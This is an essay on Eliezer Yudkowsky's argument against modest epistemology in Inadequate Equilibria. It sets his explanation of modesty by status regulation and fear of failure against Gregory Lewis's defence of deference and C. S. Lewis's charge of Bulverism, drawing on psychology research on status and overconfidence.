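# Yudkowsky's explanation of modesty by status and fear of failure, and the charge of Bulverism

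## What modesty says, and Yudkowsky's arguments against it

Modest epistemology is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the view that people should be very slow to trust their own reasoning when it conflicts with experts, with the majority, or with the usual results of people like them. Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and AI researcher, attacks the view in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when an individual can expect to do better than the surrounding institutions. The chapter "Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence" attributes modesty's appeal to fear of failing and the urge to stop people from claiming status they lack. The writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the fault of explaining an opinion by its holders' motives without first showing that it is wrong. Whether Yudkowsky commits this fault depends partly on the arguments he gives before he turns to motives.

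Most of the book is economics. Nobody should expect to predict a large company's share price better than the market does, because thousands of well-paid professionals compete to find errors in the price, and whoever finds one makes money by correcting it. Where nobody gains by correcting an error, it can last for years even though people can see it. The early chapters classify the ways this happens. "Blind Empiricism" and "Against Modest Epistemology" then argue against modesty directly, and the second-to-last chapter, on the two emotions, follows them.

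Modesty grows out of the outside view, a respectable method that judges a case by how similar cases, called its reference class, usually turn out. The inside view judges a case by its own details. In a 2002 experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked one group to describe their Christmas shopping plans in detail and another simply when they expected to finish. The planners expected to finish more than a week before Christmas and the others four days before, but both groups finished about three days before. Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for tasks as alike as two rounds of Christmas shopping. He doubts that it works for a new kind of company, because two people can each pick a reference class that suits their own conclusion, and the method gives them no way to choose between the two.

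The modest person applies the outside view to their own opinions, taking as the reference class the people who hold opinions with the same confidence. Yudkowsky uses "modesty" for a range of positions. The software developer Hal Finney took the average opinion of humanity as his default on most questions and departed from it only for strong reasons. The head of a charitable organisation held a milder version, keeping in mind that anyone should expect, before looking at the evidence, to be below average at half of all things.

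### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) is the fullest defence of modesty from that autumn. It was published on 29 October, before Yudkowsky's chapter on the two emotions, and does not reply to it. Its thesis, strong epistemic modesty, goes further than most of the positions Yudkowsky describes. The essay argues that in virtually all cases you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one epistemic peer, someone as likely as you to be right on the question.

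Suppose Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have shared all their arguments, Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about the tree but knows that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should take the midpoint, (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Over thousands of such disputes, he would make smaller errors this way than by always favouring one of them. But Adam knows as much about the pair's reliability as Oliver does. If 0.6 is the best estimate for Oliver, it is hard to see why it would not also be the best estimate for Adam.

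Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver has not, but Gregory Lewis argues that this doesn't justify going above the midpoint. Adam's 0.8 already reflects what he made of the leaves, so if he takes the midpoint and then raises it slightly because they look so oak-like to him, he counts the same evidence twice.

The gain grows with more people. Suppose n people guess a quantity independently, and their guesses scatter around the true value with standard deviation σ. A single guess is typically off by about σ, and the average of all n by about σ/√n, which is roughly a third as much with ten people and a tenth as much with a hundred. But averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares, and people who copy one another add little to the accuracy of the average, however many they are.

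Gregory Lewis concedes that plain averaging is only an approximation, and borrows a counterexample from Finney. Two coins are hidden, and two people each learn how a different one fell. Each learns that their coin shows heads, so each reports a probability of 1/2 that both do. The average is 1/2, yet once they hear each other's reports, they can be certain that both coins show heads, since anyone who had seen a tail would have reported zero. The counterexample depends on each person having evidence that the other lacks. Adam and Beatrice have pooled their evidence, so it weakens the oak case less than it might seem to.

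Deference can also mislead other people. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 after hearing Adam's 0.8, and announces only the new figure. A newcomer, Charlie, whose own look at the tree suggests 0.4, will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6. The three original opinions, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, average about 0.53. Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. People can avoid this by separating their impression, which is based on their own look at the evidence, from their all-things-considered belief, which also takes in other people's views. The impression is usually the more useful one to announce. Keeping both also answers the worry that a community of modest people would discover nothing, because a researcher can work for years on an impression while believing, all things considered, that it is probably wrong.

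### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's leading example is the Bank of Japan. He wrote in a draft that its policy was deranged because it created too little money, and a friend asked how someone outside economics could claim to know that. He answered that the bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew and no outsider could profit by correcting them, so the policy was not under the pressure that corrects a mispriced share. He had taken the criticism from economists who blog, including Scott Sumner, after judging that they had the better argument. Less than a month after the exchange, the bank, under a new governor, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real growth was then 2.3%, whereas output had been falling before.

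A short period of growth after a policy change is weak evidence that the policy caused it. The example is also awkward to use against modesty, as Yudkowsky partly sees, because he later found that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism. A modest person who took economists in general as the experts, rather than the governors of one bank, might well have sided with him. In the comments under the forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis called the case weak because Yudkowsky had got the argument from a recognised authority. He considered the book's other main success no stronger because it concerns a single patient, Yudkowsky's wife, whose winter depression Yudkowsky relieved with 130 light bulbs after ordinary lightboxes had failed. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a sloppy thinker will find a broken institution behind any expert, even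 the physicists who speak about the Higgs boson.

Yudkowsky argues against modesty as a general principle by drawing out its absurd consequences. Someone once told him that each brain is a black box that receives signals and produces opinions, and that everybody got their box at random, so nobody may start by assuming that their own is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the man did not then believe in God, as most people do. "No," the man replied. "Just no." Averaging over humanity would put the probability of God's existence at about 80%. Anyone who rejects that figure is trusting his own judgement over the majority's, and Yudkowsky asks why he himself may not do the same about the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

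The usual objection is that any crank could claim the same freedom to overrule the experts whenever his own reasoning seems good to him. One advocate of modesty asked Yudkowsky, "But then what do you say to the Republican?", since political opponents could claim that freedom too. Yudkowsky replies with a programmers' saying that no language exists in which it is hard to write bad code. Any advice about reasoning can be misused, he argues, and the people most likely to misuse the freedom to disagree will reject modesty anyway. This is sound as a point about restraining other people, but the question can also be about how you know that you are not in the Republican's position yourself.

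Rule M (for modesty) is Yudkowsky's attempt to state the rule he thinks modest people endorse. Take a broad class of beliefs, such as "my way of reasoning is better than average". People hold such beliefs for different reasons. One trusts the Bible, another trusts Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence, and most think their own reason makes them the exception. Under Rule M, you find out how often beliefs in the class are wrong and adopt that figure as your own chance of error, without using anything that sets your case apart.

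Many dreamers believe that they are awake. If a third of all the moments when people believe this occur in dreams, the rule implies that you should think it about 33% likely that you are asleep now. You may not appeal to how different waking life feels, since a dreamer could say that too. (The third presumably comes from eight hours of sleep in twenty-four. The true share must be smaller, because people do not dream all night, but the argument does not depend on the exact number.) By the same rule, a machine far more intelligent than any human should conclude that it is a patient in a psychiatric hospital, since everyone who has believed they were such a machine so far has been wrong.

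Yudkowsky argues that Rule M breaks a basic requirement of probability theory, to use all the evidence you have. Someone who knows Bayes's rule and has practised correcting their own biases should ask how accurate people with that training are. Under Rule M, they would instead ask how accurate people are who merely think they reason well. A waking person should likewise use the evidence that they are awake, even though a dreamer cannot use such evidence well.

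Modest people can also appeal to a theorem. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they disagree, and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to weaker assumptions. Yudkowsky accepts this, and agrees that if he and a trusted peer understand each other fully and still differ, at least one of them has made a mistake. But he denies that the theorem gives anyone a reason to aim at agreement. Ideal reasoners each follow the evidence, including evidence about what the other thinks, and agree as a by-product. That seems right, but it is not an objection to Adam's move to 0.6. Adam can move without aiming at agreement, because Beatrice's 0.4 is evidence about the tree, or about how well he has read it.

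Yudkowsky came to think that the theorem's conditions really held in one disagreement, with his colleague Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (effort already spent and beyond recovery). He wanted to write a careful script for local discussion groups, and she wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. The script took two months and failed. Salamon had heard out his reasons and still disagreed, and he had trusted his own sense of which of them was thinking more clearly. He concluded that this sense was no better than hers, and has since hesitated to disagree with her. He adds that the usual modest advice would not have helped, because two people who disagree have no majority to follow, and any outsider would have picked him for his better record of teaching such things.

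### How far the objections reach

Gregory Lewis defends a different rule from Rule M. He asks people to weight opinions by how reliable their holders are, counting both expertise and track record, whereas Rule M forbids you to use what distinguishes you from your class. If Adam knows more about trees than Beatrice, the two should settle on a figure nearer to his. If an expert is as much more reliable than you as an atomic clock is than a sundial, you should ignore your own opinion. A dreamer is plainly no peer of a waking person on the question of who is awake, so Lewis's rule does not lead to the 33%. It does not lead to the 80% for God either, and his own figure is about 0.1. He discounts most of the world's believers because they did not form their belief independently, and discounts philosophers of religion because that field tends to attract the religious. Better-informed people lean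 towards atheism, which lowers his figure, but the existence of some very able believers keeps it from falling close to zero.

The objections therefore apply to the man with the black boxes but not to the stronger opponent, though his position has a problem too. Each step towards that 0.1 is a judgement, made by the person whose judgement is supposed to count for so little. Yudkowsky anticipated this move. If people may defer only to members of the National Academy of Sciences, who mostly do not believe in God, theists may claim an equal right to defer to their priests. Gregory Lewis admits that in hard cases the choice of experts starts to look like the inside view and leaves room for fudging. Someone in the early 1940s who wondered whether a vastly more powerful bomb was possible would have heard "no" from specialists in explosives and "yes" from the physicists of the Manhattan Project,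 and would have needed to know some physics to tell which group had the relevant expertise.

He set out his one safeguard in the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He said that you should not stop counting people as peers merely because they disagree with you on the point at issue, since otherwise everyone could keep every opinion by declaring the other side incompetent. One commenter objected that a person who denies an obvious truth has surely shown a defect. He replied that a great many other people silently agree with you about obvious truths, and that their agreement is much of the reason to stop counting the dissenter as a peer.

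In the same comments he reduced the immodest position to two claims. The first is that the apparent experts do badly enough on a fair number of subjects for a careful outsider to beat them, and the second is that the outsider can reliably tell which subjects these are. Yudkowsky's economic arguments give real support to the first claim. The second is a factual claim about how well people choose when to disagree with experts. A tally of past calls would go a long way towards settling it, but neither man has one. Gregory Lewis has the impression that the best-known successful contrarians resemble venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance would predict but still fail more often than not. Yudkowsky reports that he was badly wrong to endorse the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity. Scott Sumner, whose view Yudkowsky followed on the Bank of Japan,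 is modest about his own judgment. He argues in public for his own theories, but holds that if he became dictator he should carry out the policy that most economists favour.

### How reviewers judged the argument

The reviews that appeared in 2017 mostly admired the economics and thought less of the chapters on modesty. Scott Aaronson's *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017) was the warmest. He called the book's answer on when to defy experts nuanced. He complained mainly that the last third recounts conversations without the details, so a reader cannot tell whether the advice was good. Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) pointed out that Philip Tetlock, who studies unusually accurate forecasters, advises people to balance the inside and outside views, whereas Yudkowsky tends to set them against each other.

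In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2017), Scott Alexander called this part the book's "biggest disappointment" and "basically a hit job on Outside Viewing". Yudkowsky had said he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people achieving great things. Alexander thought this was the wrong test, because the purpose of modesty is to keep people out of trouble. His father used to come home from time-share presentations convinced that he should buy, but didn't, because he accepted that nearly everyone impressed by such presentations turns out to be wrong. Alexander allowed that Yudkowsky might be writing for readers whom the outside view harms more than it helps. The book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, supports this reading, since Yudkowsky says there that he expects the book to help the underconfident more than the overconfident.

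Robin Hanson made the most fundamental objection in *Why Be Contrarian?* (Overcoming Bias, 2017). He saw Yudkowsky's book as two disconnected books, a large and excellent one about broken institutions and a smaller one against modesty that "largely fails". Broken institutions explain how an individual can beat official advice, but they do not show that the same person can tell which of two disagreeing experts is right. For that, Yudkowsky relies on signs of good reasoning, such as knowing Bayes's rule or having practised avoiding bias. Hanson found no evidence in the book that people who show these signs judge better, or that any advantage is large enough. An amateur who takes sides between two economists has to judge the dispute better than the economists do, not just better than the general public.

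## The two motives, and the evidence that they drive modesty

Yudkowsky thinks that anxious underconfidence and status regulation drive modesty, and that worries about overconfidence and disagreement mostly help people justify it and pass it on. He applies this to many people, not everyone, and calls his understanding of it "very imperfect and incomplete". His evidence comes mainly from conversations.

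### The fear of failing

Yudkowsky was advising someone ten minutes before he sat down for one session of work on the chapter. This person wanted to work at a startup before founding a company. They had programmed in every previous job but would not claim to be a programmer, and they expected to need three months of practice before an interview like Google's. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview to see how it went. Another person he advised liked physics but had chosen nursing because they were sure they could succeed at it. He told them that a person who never fails is attempting things far below their ability.

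Yudkowsky says the two motives share what he calls "anxious underconfidence", a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. He compares it to the social anxiety of someone who dreads a party because they might stumble over an answer, even though everyone else would soon forget it. When the fear is strong, it never occurs to people that the risky option is open to them.

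The outside view suits a person with this fear. Someone who attempts only what people like them usually manage can defend a failure by pointing to all the others who succeeded at similar things, while a person who fails at something more ambitious may look stupid for having tried. Staying within a reference class therefore protects people from blame, whether or not it gives them an accurate forecast.

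Yudkowsky suggests that people who have this fear can be recognised because they predict that they would fail and then don't test the prediction, even when a test would be easy and failure would do no real harm. This is a reasonable sign, since anyone who only wanted an accurate estimate would welcome an easy test. But it applies much better to modesty about one's own prospects than to modesty about facts. A person who defers to economists on monetary policy, or to physicists on quantum mechanics, has no test as easy as going to a single job interview.

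Bayesian Investor had felt anxious underconfidence fairly often but found Yudkowsky's explanation of it incomplete, and suggested four causes. Social rejection could be fatal until quite recently, so extreme caution once made sense. People attract less blame for a default choice than for one they visibly considered. Many judge their lives by counting right and wrong decisions, when they should add up the value each one produced. Finally, people who take "evidence" to mean what a court or a scientific journal would accept give too little weight to their own impressions. This last cause is a mistake about evidence and doesn't involve fear, so a person who makes it needs an argument more than encouragement.

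### Status and the slapdown

Yudkowsky illustrates the second motive with juggling. Someone who can juggle two balls but drops the third may conclude that they are bad at juggling, which lowers their standing, or that nobody can juggle three, which preserves it and lets them smile at the beginners who are still trying. His Orthodox Jewish parents used to tell him that they too had asked a lot of religious questions when they were young, until they recognised that some things are beyond us. He took this for arrogance at the time, but now thinks they were flinching from a painful thought towards a pleasant one.

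Anyone who has met this attitude has reason to be suspicious when an economist says that they and people like them can't outguess the price of Apple's shares. The economist can't say what is wrong with their reasoning, only that the market must already have taken it into account. To a listener who doesn't know how competing traders correct a price, this sounds like a demand to respect a mysterious and powerful authority. The economist is right in this case, for reasons unrelated to the market's prestige. Yudkowsky admits that he can't recall anyone confusing market efficiency with authority in this way. He thinks people often make the related mistake of assuming that a central bank or a medical field has good hidden reasons for what it does, when its incentives already explain its behaviour.

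He traces this respect to status regulation. Status is scarce, because not everyone in a group can lead it, and one member's gain tends to be another's loss. So when someone acts as though they had more status than others grant them, the others react much as they would if that person took their food. This reaction, the slapdown, should be hard to answer by argument, because otherwise anyone who was clever with words could talk their way to the top. "Who are you to say that?" is hard to answer because it applies whatever the other person has said.

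Yudkowsky took longest to understand that people may provoke a slapdown merely by trying. He had assumed that others objected only to people who claimed credit for things they hadn't done, and he couldn't see what was wrong with hoping to do the group a great service later. He came to believe that most people feel you must already have a certain amount of status before you may reach for a given higher level. On this view, a person with little status gives offence just by announcing an important project, before starting work on it.

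He reports that he has never had this feeling, and compares himself to an asexual person who has learned that other people feel sexual desire. *Status-Regulating Emotions*, a LessWrong post by the user lsusr, quotes his account of how evolutionary psychology and some readers' hostility towards his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* led him to conclude that the emotion must exist. Because he doesn't feel it, he has to infer it from people's tone of voice and from what they object to, and either could have another cause.

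One commenter under lsusr's post did feel the emotion, very strongly. The commenter got angry at people merely for attempting things that seemed above them, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that trying is enough to give offence. The commenter also remembered being angry at Scott Alexander's success just before reading his essays, then deciding that he deserved more of it.

Another detail fits his account less well. A second commenter, who does not have the emotion, had imagined a first-time novelist who succeeds without an apprenticeship, and predicted that critics would stay angry even after learning that the book took ten years of work. The commenter who does have the emotion reported that hearing about the hard work made the anger go away, and also suspected that people on LessWrong lack the emotion unusually often. If that suspicion is right, status regulation is a poor explanation of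 modesty among Yudkowsky's own readers, among whom he says modest norms have been spreading.

### An exchange about a hero licence

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a supplement to the book, shows the two attitudes in conflict. It is an invented conversation set in 2010, when Yudkowsky was starting the Harry Potter novel. A masked stranger from 2014 describes the novel's success by then, including that it has more reviews than any of the over 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on its website. The character Eliezer gives himself a 10% chance of doing at least that well. Pat Modesto, who knows the world of Harry Potter fan fiction, says 0.1%.

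Pat's figure comes from a reference class. Nine-tenths of the 500,000 stories are bad and nine-tenths of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. Pat generously places Eliezer in the top tenth of these, with a 1 in 500 chance of coming first, then halves that to 1 in 1,000 to allow for better stories on other sites. Eliezer gets his figure by asking which bets he would take. He would happily bet on success at 20 to 1, and would become nervous about offering anyone else 4 to 1. The geometric mean of 20 and 4 is about 9, and odds of 9 to 1 against are a 10% chance.

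Pat then asks what Eliezer has already written that could justify such a number. Eliezer answers that Pat is "demanding to see my hero license", that is, asking him to prove he has enough status to make the attempt. Pat replies, "Ad hominem; you haven't answered my question." Eliezer then concedes that the number rests mostly on intuition and private knowledge of the book he has in mind.

Pat's question was fair, because what people have written is evidence about what they will write. The stranger points out that Pat's estimates rise with a writer's respectability. Pat gives Nonjon, an established fan author, a 1 in 10 chance and the novelist Neil Gaiman 2 in 3. But writers gain respect largely by writing well, so Pat would give much the same figures when judging only ability. Pat also learns that Eliezer has not read books four to six of the original series and relies on films and a fan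 encyclopedia, and admits to feeling indignant on behalf of J. K. Rowling and the best fan authors. This reaction is more telling because it is about disrespect, though Yudkowsky wrote Pat's lines as well as his own.

The novel succeeded. A success on this scale is a hundred times more likely if the chance was 10% than if it was 0.1%, so it would be strong evidence against Pat's method if Yudkowsky had written down his estimate in 2010. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the outcome, and he picked this project out of everything he had attempted.

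### Why people complain of overconfidence

Yudkowsky's main evidence from everyday life is that people who try to do much better than usual hear many heated accusations of overconfidence, while people who attempt less than their record would justify are hardly ever told they are underconfident. The two errors are equally bad as errors of estimation, since giving a 30% chance to things that happen half the time is as inaccurate as giving them 70%. He also notices that modest people seem horrified by the thought of a crank getting away with something, as if they were guarding a resource against theft. He argues that if they cared only about accuracy, they would correct both errors and treat the crank as one more person with a mistaken probability.

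The asymmetry has explanations that do not involve status. An overconfident surgeon or fund manager harms other people, who then complain, while underconfident people mostly harm themselves. One commenter on the chapter suggested that in the past a mammoth would have killed an overconfident hunter, while an underconfident one would have gone hungry but lived to try again, so groups learned to restrain bold people. Overconfidence may also be more common than underconfidence.

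Another commenter thought that most critics were just judging the odds, but was annoyed when someone with no chance of succeeding announced a grand plan and collected prestige for it in advance. The commenter added that when every expert in a field says you will fail, that is strong evidence that you will, and you can't dismiss it by saying they are protecting their status. This is a good defense of the critics' forecast, but it explains their indignation less well, because low odds don't usually make people indignant. People don't resent a stranger for buying a lottery ticket. A buyer who claimed to know the winning number would irritate them, though, and they might be objecting to the false claim as much as to the presumption.

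Discussions of this kind often leave "status" undefined, and one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that LessWrong's writers use it as a magic word that can explain anything. Psychologists have a definition and have tested some of its consequences. *Knowing Your Place* (Anderson, Srivastava and colleagues, 2006) defines status as the prominence, respect and influence a person has in the eyes of others. It argues that people judge their own status accurately because those who overrate it risk losing the group's acceptance.

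*Punishing Hubris*, by Cameron Anderson and colleagues, reports three tests of that idea. The first used social relations analysis, in which members of laboratory groups rated one another, to compare each person's view of their own status with the group's view. The second was an experiment that manipulated whether people overrated their status, and the third looked at groups outside the laboratory. Members who overrated their status were less liked and were paid less for their work. Most people, however, judged their status accurately.

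These results support the central part of Yudkowsky's account, that groups penalise people who claim more status than others grant them. *Misperceiving Your Place* (Anderson and Spataro, 2005) also describes an asymmetry like his. The group may collectively punish people who overestimate their place. It doesn't rebuke people who underestimate it, but they make too little use of the influence they have and eventually lose standing.

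Experiments suggest, however, that overconfidence about ability can raise a person's status. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, proposed that people overrate their abilities because it helps them gain status. PsyPost's *Why are people overconfident so often* describes one of their studies, in which students said which names and terms they recognised from a list that mixed real ones, such as Robespierre and the *Lusitania*, with invented ones, such as Queen Shaddock and Galileo Lovano. The students who claimed to know the most invented names had the highest status in their groups at the end of the semester. Their classmates did not find them arrogant, and Anderson said that the most overconfident people were "considered the most beloved."

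Mayiwar and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, repeated another of the 2012 studies. For each standard deviation increase in desire for status, people overrated their performance relative to others by an additional 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28). With a different measure of the desire for status, the figure was 0.31 (0.22 to 0.39). The researchers then put people in a competitive or a cooperative group. Competition increased the desire for status, and people who wanted status more were more overconfident, but competition had no direct effect on overconfidence. The association is therefore well supported, but it is unclear whether wanting status causes people to overrate themselves.

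The two sets of findings are compatible if groups punish people for claiming rank but reward them for claiming ability when the claim is believed. The students in the invented-names study claimed only to know things, and their classmates had no reason to doubt them. Someone who announces an ambitious plan is claiming an ability, but listeners may hear a claim to rank, so the announcement could bring admiration or a slapdown. Yudkowsky describes only the slapdown. His explanation also requires that slapdowns in small groups lead people to believe they should defer to experts, and none of these experiments examines that belief. A direct test would measure how strongly people fear failure and resent upstarts, and whether those who score highest give more weight to experts.

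### Whether people defer too much

An early commenter on the chapter, who considers strong modesty correct, thought that overconfidence was more common than the excessive modesty that worried Yudkowsky. Suppose half of all people are 90% confident that something is true and the other half are 90% confident that it is false. Only half of them are right, so on average their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 40 percentage points. The commenter said that most of the world looks like this, and explained it by incentives. Investors and followers reward leaders who are sure of themselves, employers prefer candidates who oversell their abilities, and deferring to a dull consensus doesn't attract romantic partners. On this account, people need a motive to be immodest, and these incentives provide several. The commenter admitted to failing to live by modesty for these reasons, and said that living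 by it would take "a monastic discipline".

Experiments on advice support the claim that people generally defer too little. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate, and may then revise their own. Most people revise their estimates less than they should for accuracy. In *Social information use and social information waste* (2021), Olivier Morin and colleagues counted 45 studies in which people made too little use of information from others and 4 in which they made too much. If fear and status regulation push people towards deference, they are usually too weak in these settings to overcome people's attachment to their own first answers.

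This evidence counts against Yudkowsky's account of how people form beliefs more than against his account of ambition. Participants who privately guess a quantity risk no humiliation, so the experiments are unlikely to reveal anxious underconfidence. Someone who is too stubborn about facts could still be too timid about job interviews. The would-be physicist who chose nursing, for example, had not deferred to anyone's opinion about physics.

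Yudkowsky cites *Superforecasting*, in which Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe volunteers in forecasting tournaments who predicted world events better than professional analysts. The strongest predictor of joining the top group was commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, which was about three times as powerful as the next strongest, intelligence. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that the best forecasters believe they can do better than others and work at it, whereas people who think good judgement means accepting their limits never start. The finding counts against that kind of despair. But it does not isolate the effect of believing that one can beat other people, and a modest person who changes their mind on hearing others' opinions is also updating their beliefs.

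The tournaments also produced evidence for modesty, because averages of many people's forecasts beat nearly every individual forecaster. This doesn't conflict with the finding about self-improvement if forecasters follow Gregory Lewis's advice to work hard on their own impressions but bet on the average. Improving their own impressions also makes the average better.

In reply to the commenter who blamed incentives, a defender of Yudkowsky argued that different groups err in different directions. Yudkowsky says that internet commenters are often overconfident. His claim is about the people he talks to in person, and he estimates that about 90% of his recent advice to them has been to be less underconfident and 10% to be less overconfident. The defender added that in Dunning and Kruger's experiment the worst performers greatly overrated themselves while the best underrated themselves, so a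 talented group might well lean towards underconfidence. This is weak evidence, because people near the top of a ranking have little room to overrate their place in it, and random error alone would pull their guesses downwards.

The 90% is weak evidence too, because people who ask for career advice are likely to be less sure of themselves than people who don't. Another member of the effective altruism community, whose leading members are among those the defender had in mind, independently worried that its habits of hedging and deference encourage people to hold themselves back and to feel that they need permission to work on important problems. However, a commenter under Gregory Lewis's essay understood him to believe that arrogance and overconfidence are much bigger problems in the core of that community. The defender said that this should be an empirical question, and for beliefs it could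 be fairly easy to answer. Members could record their probabilities for events that will soon be settled, alongside the average forecast, and see whether they lose more accuracy by departing from the average or by staying close to it.

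## Is the explanation Bulverism?

C. S. Lewis wrote about Bulverism in a magazine in 1941 and published a longer essay under that title in 1944. He criticized Freudians, who traced people's opinions to hidden complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to economic class. In his examples, a Freudian attributes people's belief that Elizabeth I was a great queen to their feelings about their mothers, and a Marxist says people think freedom is good because they belong to the class that free markets enrich. Neither examines Elizabeth's reign or the case for freedom.

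Lewis asks these critics whether hidden influences taint all thoughts or only some, and whether a tainted thought must be false. If all thoughts are tainted and the taint discredits them, Freud's and Marx's theories are discredited too. If the taint doesn't discredit them, it doesn't discredit Christianity either. Downing, in *C. S. Lewis Among the Postmodernists*, compares this with a paradox named after the sociologist Karl Mannheim. If economic interests lie behind every ideology, whose interests does Marxism serve, and how did Marx see past his own?

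The critics can still say that only some thoughts are tainted, but then they need a way to tell which. C. S. Lewis imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the sum, because studying his wishes can't settle it. If they find a mistake, it may then be worth asking what led him to make it.

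Ezekiel Bulver is the imaginary founder of the opposite method. At five, he heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realised that he could win arguments without refuting anybody. His father was right, and anyone who doubted him could have checked the proof.

Both sides of any dispute can explain their opponents' beliefs by motives or personal history. Critics of Christianity say that comfortable clergymen had good reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven, and C. S. Lewis answers that modern people have good reason to hope that nobody will punish them for abandoning Christian morality. Downing mentions a later example by Paul Vitz, who found that Voltaire, Freud and other well-known atheists had troubled relationships with their fathers. Even if all these explanations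 were correct, they would not show whether God exists.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Bulverism is close to the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false solely by its origin. Someone who concludes that the father's theorem is false because a man stated it commits the genetic fallacy. A Bulverist assumes without argument that the theorem is false, then says the father believes it because he is a man.

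A debunking argument has a more limited aim. You show that something unconnected with the truth produced a belief, and conclude that the belief deserves less trust. The belief may still be true, just as a room may happen to be at 20 degrees when its thermometer is stuck there. The philosopher Roger White used the everyday form of the argument, "You Just Believe That Because…", as the title of a paper. The argument works only if the cause did produce the belief and would have done so whether or not the belief was true, and if the believer has no other good support for it.

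C. S. Lewis himself accepts an argument of this kind. Later in the essay he says that a belief is worthless if it has only causes and no reasons behind it. He objects to people who assume that their opponents' beliefs have only causes while their own have reasons.

Psychology is useless in the bank example because anyone can check the accounts. If we had only the man's word for his balance, a habit of overestimating his wealth would be a good reason to doubt him. We often have to rely on what people tell us, and their motives affect how far we should trust it.

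A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose people endorse modesty with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. An endorsement is then three times as likely if modesty is right, so hearing one should raise a listener's confidence in modesty from 50% to 75%. Now suppose fear or status would make 80% of people endorse modesty whether it was right or wrong, while the other 20% judge as before. The probability of an endorsement becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if modesty is right and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if it is wrong. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.14, so an endorsement should raise the listener's confidence only from 50% to 53%. The listener would need more than eight independent endorsements to get as much support as one gave before.

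In this example, a rejection of modesty would remain equally strong evidence against it, because only people without the motive ever reject it. A rejection is seven times as likely if modesty is wrong as if it is right, both before the change (0.7/0.1) and after it (0.14/0.02). But contrarians have motives too. If 80% of people would reject modesty to look bold, whether or not it is right, the ratio for a rejection would fall from 7 to 0.94/0.82, or about 1.15.

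Nobody has measured either percentage. The calculation also concerns only how much people's opinions are worth as evidence. The mathematics of averaging guesses is the same whatever motive someone has for citing it.

### The order of the book

Yudkowsky brought up the word "Bulverism" himself, and no named critic appears to have applied it to his chapter. He begins the chapter by saying there is "a strict order to debate". Even with someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, he argues, you should first explain how we know it doesn't, and then discuss the biases that might have misled them. He wants people to treat a new idea at first as though it had fallen from the sky on a USB stick, with no believers to psychoanalyse.

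Yudkowsky presents his economics and his case against Rule M before he discusses motives, and nobody seems to have accused him of doing otherwise. But arguing first isn't enough to satisfy C. S. Lewis's rule, under which you must actually show that the other person is wrong before you explain why.

Part of the chapter would be legitimate even if modesty were correct. Yudkowsky says that in that case he would still warn people not to confuse the principle with the emotions. For example, someone may follow a doctor's good advice out of fear of looking arrogant. Noticing the fear is still useful, because the same fear may stop them from asking for a second opinion next time.

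Elsewhere he does treat the motive as evidence against modesty. He becomes suspicious when a supposed rule of reasoning resembles status regulation and doesn't seem to fit the account of correct reasoning of probability theorists such as E. T. Jaynes. He compares himself to an asexual decision theorist who is told that the pure mathematics of decision requires every possible agent to value sex. The theorist would suspect that a human desire had got into the argument. Yudkowsky likewise doubts that modesty is one of the rules that aliens would discover.

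This debunking argument is a fair reason to check how people derive the rule. But anyone can check Gregory Lewis's derivation, and none of its steps depends on status. One of his comparisons is with taking several readings from a bad thermometer, which aliens with bad thermometers would presumably also do.

### Whether the arguments were answered

Yudkowsky's refutation of Rule M doesn't apply to Gregory Lewis's rule, which takes people's reliability into account. Anyone who relied on that refutation to explain Lewis's essay by fear or status would therefore be Bulverising. The chapter doesn't mention the essay, but Yudkowsky claims too much when he writes as though he had dealt with modesty "as a pure idea".

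Discrediting modesty's supporters would do little to weaken Gregory Lewis's case, because he doesn't rely on their numbers. He says that few people hold so strong a view, and that it is a minority position among epistemologists and among the friends he considers more intelligent than himself. A modest person should therefore apparently defer to the majority and become less modest. Yudkowsky could press this objection without saying anything about anyone's emotions. Lewis suggests in reply that his opponents may be defending only a right to stand firm, without claiming that standing firm makes people more accurate. He adds that other theories, including Bayesian ones, also run into trouble when applied to themselves. He exempts modesty from its own rule, and admits that this is inelegant.

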